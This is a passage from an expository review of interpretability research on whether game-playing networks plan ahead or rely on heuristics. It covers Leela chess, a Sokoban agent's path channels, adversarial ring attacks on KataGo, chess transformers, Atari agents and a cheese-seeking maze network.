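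### Look-ahead as one influence among several

The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is reasonably strong for difficult puzzles with forced lines, and strongest when the line starts with a sacrifice. It depends on consistent results from several interventions, and the evidence from the rook, bishop and knight heads is the hardest to explain by a simple sacrifice pattern. How the network carries out the calculation remains unclear. Researchers have traced planning in more detail in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

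But later layers can outweigh what the look-ahead adds to the residual stream, so it does not always determine the move. In the queen sacrifice on f1, look-ahead raises the score of the capture, and the last layers lower it in favour of safer moves. A bag of heuristics combines its rules in the same way, but here one of the contributions depends on the consequences of future moves.

Whether the network uses search or heuristics is therefore three questions: whether it computes the consequences of future moves in a given position, whether it would still prefer the same move if that computation failed, and whether that preference reaches the output. On the forgotten puzzles, the network usually does compute the consequences, at least sometimes would not prefer the same move if that computation failed, and by definition does not carry the preference through to the output. All three answers may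 be different for a quiet position in an ordinary game, and none of these studies measured them there.

A missed checkmate is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot look ahead, which limits any test based on play alone, including tests on unfamiliar positions. A researcher who finds a look-ahead mechanism also cannot assume that the network will play the move it supports. In normal use, Leela's outside search hides much of this problem. The policy alone plays none of the forgotten solutions, by definition, but the engine found 53.7% of them when the search could examine eight positions and 97.8% when it could examine 800.

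## A planning mechanism traced in the weights of a Sokoban agent

In the Sokoban agent, researchers have followed the computation down to the weights that add the next push to a plan.

### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible. A player who always pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target will often get stuck, for instance because the first box blocks the way for the others.

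Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The agent played levels, earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and lost a small amount for every move. The training was model-free, so the agent had no game simulator or search program to use. Leela's policy network, by contrast, learned from the output of a search.

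The agent's network has three layers, and each stores its internal state as 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers forms a map across the board, called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. The layers are convolutional, meaning they update the maps with small grids of weights, called kernels, and apply the same kernel at every square. A 3 × 3 kernel lets a square's new value depend on that square and its eight neighbours. The network is recurrent, so it carries its state over from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick.

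After training, the agent solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Later studies mostly use harder levels, which Guez and colleagues selected by discarding levels that earlier agents could solve.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour that a planner should show, rather than defining planning by what happens inside an agent. One such behaviour is getting better results with more time to think, so they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This let the network process the same board repeatedly before the agent's first move. The agent's results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

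This was an important early sign of planning, but it is weak evidence on its own. A 3 × 3 kernel moves information only one square at a time, so many rules that depend on distant parts of the board would work better after more repetitions. The size of the improvement is also a poor measure of planning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that six extra steps raised the agent's success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. A much weaker version, with one layer that runs once per move, gained slightly more, from 28.1% to 33.9%.

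In an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the same group (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) looked at levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking steps. Without the extra thinking steps, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, so the extra time seems to prevent greedy pushes.

The agent often walks in a loop near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. When researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of these early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent's next 30 or more moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels. The agent has apparently learned to take extra time to compute when it needs it. But a rule such as "don't push until the internal state has settled" could produce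 the same behaviour, whatever the network computes in the meantime.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished playing the level.

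The probe for a square reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores there. It did far better than a probe given the raw contents of the same square. That baseline is weak because it has no information about the walls and boxes around the square. Still, the result means that the network has brought information about its own future moves to the squares where they will happen.

Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a route map, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the map became steadily more accurate at predicting its later moves. In individual levels, they saw several paths grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They also saw the network replace a direct but impossible route with a longer one. These levels are selected examples, though, and the map could become more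 accurate without influencing the agent's moves.

They therefore changed the map. If $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ is the network's state at a square and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the probe's vector for answer $k$, the intervention is

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent, and in another 200 they were paths for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

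| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size also worked fairly often, though their success rate varied widely from one set to the next, so the probe's success rates overstate its effect. The probe's vectors still worked much more often than random ones in most cases, with the smallest difference for the box's route in layer 1.

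These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried similar interventions on standard hard levels. They could make a box go in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The agent may be checking the imposed plan against the board. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that they changed only one square, so the neighbouring squares still held parts of the old plan.

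Changing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with over 90% in the handmade levels. The later study suggests this is because the agent's planned steps affect its moves only while it isn't pushing a box, and the handmade levels tested the walk to the boxes.

### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

The 2025 study found that single channels already hold the plan, so the probes are unnecessary. For example, a channel for pushes to the right has a strong value on every square from which the network plans to push a box right. Taufeeque and colleagues call such channels path channels. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand.

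| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes | 20 |
| Future steps of the agent | 10 |
| Pushes or steps in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels. Some mainly cover pushes in the next ten steps, and others cover pushes up to about 50 steps away. This lets the agent plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

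The researchers then examined the kernels that connect these channels. At the start of a level, some kernels use the board layout to set initial values in the path channels at squares next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then extend these values into paths. If a square has a high value for "push right", the forward kernel raises the same value on the square to its right, because that is where the box would land. The backward kernel raises it on the square to the left, because a push from there could bring the box to the current square. The network uses the forward kernels to build paths from the boxes and the backward kernels to build them from the targets.

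Other kernels make a path turn, but their weights are smaller, so a path continues straight where it can. Obstacles such as walls contribute negative values, which the extension kernels also spread along the path, weakening it. Where two directions are represented at the same square in the short-term channels, each reduces the other until the stronger one dominates.

### A small board worked by hand

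Suppose the box is at B2, the target is at D4, and there are walls at B4, at C3 and all around the board.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | |
| **B** | | box | | wall | |
| **C** | | | wall | | |
| **D** | | | | target | |

The rules here are a simplified version of the network's kernels. Paths grow by one square per step and stop where a path from the box meets one from the target. A path that runs into a wall gets a negative value there, and this value then cancels one square of the path per step. On the box's square, "push right" starts slightly stronger than "push down". The table leaves out all other pushes, such as pushing the box onto the target from above.

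| Step | Squares with "push right" | Squares with "push down" | Stronger push at B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B2, D3 | B2 | Right |
| 1 | B2, B3, D2, D3 | B2, C2 | Right |
| 2 | B2, B3, D2, D3; negative at B4 | B2, C2 | Right |
| 3 | B2, D2, D3 | B2, C2 | Right |
| 4 | D2, D3 | B2, C2 | Down |

At step 0, D3 already has a value because a push to the right from there would put the box on the target. The path grows backward from D3 to D2, where it meets the path going down from the box. Meanwhile, the path to the right reaches the wall at B4, and the negative value removes it square by square. By step 4, the complete plan is to push the box down from B2 and C2, then right from D2 and D3.

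If the agent had to move after step 3, it would push the box to B3, where the walls at B4 and C3 would trap the box permanently. With one more step, the agent makes a different decision. This suggests why extra time helps on larger or more complicated boards. Without it, the agent may have to make its first push before the negative values from a distant dead end have travelled back to the box.

### Tests of the mechanism

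Taufeeque and colleagues found a real case of this on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target ran into a wall, negative values weakened it, and another route replaced it. When they forced the values at that wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall.

To see how general this is, they searched 512 levels for planned pushes that lost more than half their strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is expected, since negative values in the short-term channels also come from the competition between directions.

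The researchers tested the competition between routes separately, on a board with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the connections between the "push down" and "push right" channels to zero, both routes remained.

The researchers also tested where the network stores its plan. They erased what certain channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

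The researchers also changed channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. It worked 99.7% of the time for one group of channels that hold the next move, but that result isn't evidence of planning, because any agent needs to represent its next move somewhere, even if it never considers later moves.

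Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed one trained network by hand. Using an automatic version of the method, they found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they had trained from different random starting points. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

### The parts without an explanation

The most obvious gap in this account is that 21 channels are unlabelled. The summary above also simplifies the kernels. The forward and backward patterns are clear in averages over many kernels, but most individual kernels match them only roughly, for example with the pattern shifted by a square.

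A more serious gap concerns levels with several boxes. A short conventional program can find a route for one box past fixed walls, but much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes that get in each other's way, so that the order of the pushes matters. The network sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, dealing with another and then returning to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when it switches, and they report that a small change to an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The mechanism they traced therefore explains how the network finds a route better than it explains how the network decides among boxes.

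### Local rules that build on one another

Each extension kernel takes input from at most nine squares, so it is about as narrow as the rules in the arithmetic and Othello studies. But the rules in a bag of heuristics largely act independently, whereas an extension kernel has nothing to extend until an earlier step has put a value on a neighbouring square.

A convolutional network applies the same kernels at every square whatever it learns, so the fact that a kernel works everywhere is only limited evidence about what this network learned. Training had to discover a kernel whose output can serve as its own next input. With such kernels, the network doesn't need a separate rule for each route. An empty 8 × 8 board has 3,432 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, but an idealised version of the mechanism needs only 24 kernels: eight for straight lines and 16 for turns, counting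 forward and backward growth separately.

The length of a path then depends on how often the kernels run. This fits the results in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), where Sokoban agents that carried their state from move to move did best with two to four layers per step. Agents without this memory benefited from more layers, and the largest were still improving at 16.

Failures on large boards provide better evidence. The original output layer works for only one board size, so in their 2024 study Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes to test other sizes. On simple zigzag corridors, the network solved boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on larger ones, however much time it had. The 2025 study found that it failed because the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the state by 1.2 let the same network solve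 zigzags up to 25 × 25, though larger factors could make the plans unstable. Stronger weights should let a process that repeatedly extends a path continue further, but they would not add routes to a stored collection.

One could object that the extension rules are themselves heuristics, since "continue straight", "work back from the target" and "retreat from a wall" are simple cues that don't guarantee a solution. The 2024 study supports part of this objection. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not do this. The researchers had found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

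The 2025 results weaken the objection, because they show two routes in the network at once and a mechanism that removes one of them. But the network chooses between routes crudely. It does not seem to compare their lengths, and it usually chooses short routes only because they are complete first. Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's starting state to contain two unfinished routes, of length 13 and 7. When each was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter.

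Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels nevertheless work somewhat like a value function, because targets and obstacles send positive and negative values along the paths. They count the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This definition is easy to meet. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on the project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that spreads positive and negative marks through a maze. A junction becomes negative if all the marks that reach it are negative, and positive otherwise. This method always finds the path in a maze without loops, and the author calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", though one with a very limited range of goals.

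The objection matters less to whether the network looks ahead. The network computes where a box would be after a push, accounts for obstacles there, and uses the result to choose its current move. This is look-ahead even if every kernel involved is a heuristic. Whether it is also search depends on whether a race between routes counts as comparing them.

Researchers could test whether the network does more than run such a race by using levels where the first route completed would block another box. An agent that relied on the race alone should take that route and get stuck. The 2024 study found that extra time helps the agent avoid early pushes in levels of roughly this type, so the network may also have a mechanism that takes the other boxes into account when choosing a route for one, though nobody has traced it yet.

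## What failures on unfamiliar positions can show

The Sokoban agent fails on large zigzag corridors because the values in its path channels fade, but someone who saw only the failures might conclude that it had memorised routes for small boards. People often infer from failures on odd inputs that an agent uses shallow rules, though most studies of such failures look only at how the agent plays.

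### A Go program that loses while searching

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, combines a network with an outside search, as Leela does. The number of visits measures how much the search explores. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

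Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other networks, called adversaries, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. KataGo badly misjudges how safe such a group is. The second adversary beats KataGo even when the hand-written rule is switched off:

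| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a mistake that a human would avoid. KataGo is built to look ahead, yet it still lost 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. An agent can therefore make a crude mistake even with a very large search, so we can't determine from failure alone whether an agent searches.

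The search relies on the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions it reaches, so it doesn't prevent the mistake. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, leaving the group undefended looks fine until the search reaches the capture. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. More visits make the search more likely to find the capture in time, which fits the falling win rates in the table.

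The fault therefore seems to lie in how the network evaluates positions, but that evaluation need not be a bag of heuristics. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local algorithm for deciding whether a group survives, and that this algorithm fails on larger groups. A made-up example shows how a sensible procedure could go wrong on rings. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Suppose each stone passes messages about these spaces to its neighbours. In most groups, messages that reach a stone from opposite sides are about different spaces. In a ring, messages about one space can travel both ways round to the same stone, so the network counts that space twice. Such a procedure would have a short description and work for most groups. Its failure would resemble that of the remainder rules on sums above 90.

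Part of the developer's suggestion was that the short reach of the convolutional layers caused the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly. It reached top human level with 32,768 visits, but a retrained adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. So the weakness can occur without convolutional layers. But a transformer can also learn a local procedure, so the result doesn't refute the rest of the suggestion. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network with alternating convolutional and transformer blocks significantly reduced the attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a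 program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions.

### What happened after retraining

A single failure reveals little about a network's mechanism, but what the network learns from correction reveals more. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new network, even without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

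Tseng and colleagues continued this contest against later versions of KataGo. They also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated network. The table gives the win rates of the newest ring attacks against each network. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

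| Defended network | Attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | | 42% |

The successful rings differed in size, location and the stones they enclosed. To a human these differences are minor, and the defence is equally easy in every case. A network that had learned a general test for whether a ring is safe should have handled them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned does not transfer smoothly between variants. This is the Go studies' best evidence for narrow rules, because it shows how far each correction generalises.

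But the adversaries are trained to find remaining errors, so their win rates don't measure the share of all rings that the network misjudges. A network using a general test that rarely fails could still lose many games to an opponent that keeps steering towards those failures. One adversary from a separate training run won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A moderate amount of search was enough to defend against at least that attack.

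Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, which decides whether the ring is complete. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Retraining on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests where the misjudgement might arise, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show what the channels compute.

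### Chess networks without outside search

KataGo fails on positions that beginners can handle, even though it uses search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case, a chess network that plays very well with no outside search. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in these positions, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. To play, the network predicts this chance for each legal move and picks the move with the highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

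Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues argue that this rules out memorisation and suggests that the network has learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because a large collection of reusable rules would also work on new positions. The network plays without an external search algorithm, but that doesn't show that it relies on such rules. Jenner and colleagues note that it is similar to Leela in architecture and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally.

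Some of the network's failures have causes unrelated to its reasoning. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also sometimes fails to finish games it is clearly winning. The training labels, which came from Stockfish, gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Training on these labels didn't favor the faster checkmate, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing either. A program with a perfect understanding of chess would have the same problems if it received only these inputs and chose its moves only by these labels.

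In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a similar network on positions unlike any in its training data. They trained it to name Stockfish's best move, and removed all training positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens. They also tested it on Chess960, which has the usual rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. The network could name any move, including illegal ones.

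| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Artificial boards with many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

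A bag of heuristics could produce the high rate of legal moves, which Mészáros and colleagues take as evidence that the network has learned more structure than statistical pattern-matching would provide. A rule for how a queen moves from d4 applies whether the board has one queen or three, and Othello-GPT largely uses narrow detectors to find legal moves on new boards. The illegal moves are more informative. On the unfamiliar puzzles, every illegal move was by a pinned piece, exposing its own king to check. To rule out such a move, the network has to combine information about at least three pieces. It got this wrong in only 4 of 342 positions with a pinned piece.

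The figures for move quality are harder to interpret. The network matched Stockfish's first choice far more often in puzzles than in other positions, partly because a puzzle has only one good move. With three queens there may be many winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily bad. In Chess960, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, which is not far above chance. In the starting position, the network and Stockfish in practice choose among about 12 moves, and a random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice, so it does pick good moves more often than chance would.

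In full games, the size of the drop depended on the opponent. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network ranked between levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as before. The Lichess rating would then stay level because the opponents got worse too. The tests against Stockfish suggest that the network relies on familiar types of position, but human grandmasters also rely on them, and they can still calculate. The network is also far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, so the results may not apply to stronger networks.

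### Atari agents on easier games

If an agent does worse on an unfamiliar task, the task may simply be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. They changed values in the memory of running Atari games. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one modified version all the cars stand still.

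Pong is the clearest example of what such a test can reveal. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The agent's task was unchanged, yet trained agents did worse, because they had been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. An earlier study had used importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect an agent's choice, and these marked the ball and both paddles. The maps gave no obvious sign of the problem because they can't show what the agent uses each object for.

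To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers had people practise 15 of the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. People did much better on the changed version of 11 games and somewhat better on two. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from images, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

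The results show that the agents depended on features of the original games that people can do without, but the agents may still have been planning ahead rather than only reacting to the current screen. An agent could predict the ball's path several steps ahead and still fail in Pong if it used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. An agent that planned its way across the road could fail among stationary cars if it had learned to predict that cars always move. Both agents would be looking ahead, but with wrong starting information or a wrong model of the game.

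Robustness also didn't depend on whether an agent used simple rules. The agents with the smallest overall drop on unfamiliar versions of the games, about 20%, were SCoBots. Their policies are decision trees, which are explicit lists of conditions and so closer to a written set of rules than any of the neural networks in the study. SCoBots receive the positions and properties of objects instead of raw images, so changes of colour hardly affect them.

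### A maze network with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines both the behaviour and the internal computation of a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. An earlier team had trained the network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

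The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separate at what they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple statistical model was 82.4% accurate using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the path from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even when the path length was the same. A planner that only minimised the number of steps would ignore that distance, because walls can make a nearby square a long walk away.

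These statistics show what influences the choice, but not why the network sometimes goes past the cheese. It might fail to locate cheese that is far from the corner, or it might locate the cheese and still favour the corner. To tell which, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Of its 128 channels, 11 had high values near the cheese, and in their examples these high values followed the cheese when they moved it around the maze.

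They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the route mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in channel 55, was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze. In a test on small mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.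 Squares far from the usual route to the top right were hard to reach with any edit.

The researchers could also change the two preferences separately. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and applying both changes at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did little to make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did little to keep it away from the corner. So the preferences are at least partly separate, but the researchers couldn't adjust either one freely in both directions.

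This evidence favours the second explanation for the network's failures, that it usually locates the cheese but can be drawn more strongly to the corner. Similarly, in Leela's forgotten puzzles, later layers can override a winning move that earlier layers preferred. The maze experiments do not show how the network finds a route to its destination. It may compute a path through the maze or combine local cues about walls and directions, and its choice of destination is compatible with both.

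The internal experiments relied on the behavioural ones to find the decision squares. At most squares, the routes to the cheese and the corner lead in the same direction, so an edit that changed the network's destination would have no visible effect there. The pair of Go positions that differ by one stone could likewise show researchers where to measure. They could copy the layer-26 channels from the position with the broken ring into the one with the complete ring, and check whether KataGo's estimate of its winning chances changes. If the estimate became accurate and the search then saved the group, the original failure would have come from the network's evaluation, not the search.

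## Applying the same tests to game agents

Copying activations between two Go positions could show where KataGo misjudges a ring-shaped group, but not whether narrow rules or a local algorithm cause the mistake. The arithmetic and Othello studies came closer to answering that kind of question for their own networks. Their experiments suggest six tests for any claim that a network uses a bag of heuristics:

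1. A few components can do the task while the rest stay at their average activations.
2. A fixed procedure matches most of these components with a rule.
3. Disabling the components for one rule harms only the cases that the rule covers.
4. The network still works when written rules replace the components.
5. The rules predict which cases the network gets wrong.
6. A rival algorithm, fitted to the same network, explains the results less well.

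An exact algorithm could pass every test except the comparison with a rival. In the binary adder, for instance, each check has a clear label, affects only the sums it covers and is easy to replace with a written rule.

The same tests also work for a claim that an agent looks ahead. The components then stand for parts of a plan, and the rival explanation is a set of heuristics. In the table, the marks for arithmetic and Othello are about the proposed rules, while those for Leela and the Sokoban agent are about the proposed look-ahead. The marks are this reference's own judgement, and "not tried" means that none of the studies it covers ran the test.

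| Test | Arithmetic | Othello-GPT | Leela | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few components suffice | Passed: 200 neurons per layer | Not tried | Not tried | Partly: 59 of 96 channels |
| A fixed procedure labels most of them | Passed: 91% | Partly: 45% in layer 5 | Not tried | Partly: 75 of 96, mostly by hand |
| Disabling a rule harms only its cases | Partly: other cases suffer less | Partly: other cases suffer about half as much | Partly: heads for the piece that moves | Partly: path channels as a group |
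| Written rules can replace components | Not tried | Partly: all layers but the last | Not tried | Not tried |
| The rules predict the errors | Partly: slightly weaker support for the right answer | Not tried | Failed: it often looks ahead and still errs | Passed for long paths |
| A rival is tested and excluded | Failed: the trigonometric account survives | Not tried | Partly: a weaker network as a screen | Partly: success on larger boards |

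Some of these marks are debatable. Du and colleagues, with a shorter list of rules, could label only about 20% of their arithmetic neurons, so a stricter judge might not give a pass for labelling. Leela's failed mark comes from the forgotten puzzles, where finding look-ahead doesn't tell us whether the network will play the winning move. A preference for safe moves accounts for more of these errors, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does not explain how the network implements it. The Sokoban agent does best on the error-prediction test, because its fading path channels explain its failures on large boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (walls included).

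### Rivals that few studies fit

Researchers rarely fit both an algorithm, such as look-ahead, and a set of heuristics to the same network. Jenner and colleagues used a small network to screen out positions that simple patterns could handle. They did not build the best heuristic account of Leela they could and show where it fails, and they leave open how the network might combine look-ahead with simple heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account of addition a partial view, but they matched neurons only with their own families of rules. They did not compare, for example, how well a wave with period 10 and the rule "the result ends in 5" fit the same neuron.

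Both kinds of study can therefore succeed on the same network. The work on comparing lengths is an exception, because Sasaki and colleagues fitted crude cues and the exact margin to the same preferences. The crude cues did far better on close comparisons, where the exact margin should have done better if the model were computing it.

### What carries over to Leela

Leela has about four times as many parameters as Othello-GPT but slightly fewer MLP neurons. The version in the look-ahead studies has 15 layers of 1,024 neurons, or 15,360 in total, while Othello-GPT has 16,384. Fitting a decision tree to every neuron is therefore feasible.

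Leela is easier to test than Othello-GPT in one respect, because it receives the board directly. A tree that tests which piece is on g6 uses a fact that the network has from the start, whereas the trees for Othello-GPT's early layers had an unfair advantage because they could use a disc's true colour before the network had computed it. Leela's input also shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a rule doesn't need separate versions for White and Black.

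A neuron applies the same weights at all 64 squares, so one decision tree could describe it at every square if the tree tested features relative to that square, such as whether an enemy pawn stands one square diagonally ahead. A sample of 10,000 board positions would then provide 640,000 examples for each neuron.

### What does not carry over

Nikankin and colleagues could list every pair of numbers in their range and plot a neuron's complete activation map. Nobody can do this for chess, where there are 197,281 ways to play just the first two turns by each player. A neuron's label therefore depends on which positions are sampled. If a neuron responds most strongly to a rare mating pattern that isn't in the sample, a tree will describe only its weaker responses to ordinary positions.

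The heuristics to look for in arithmetic are obvious rules about digits, ranges and remainders, and in Othello they would involve the lines of discs that determine legal moves. Chess has no agreed list of heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses the evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, while *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a network that imitates human players, uses 93 labelled chess concepts. If few neurons can be labelled, it could be because the network doesn't use heuristics or because the researchers chose the wrong list.

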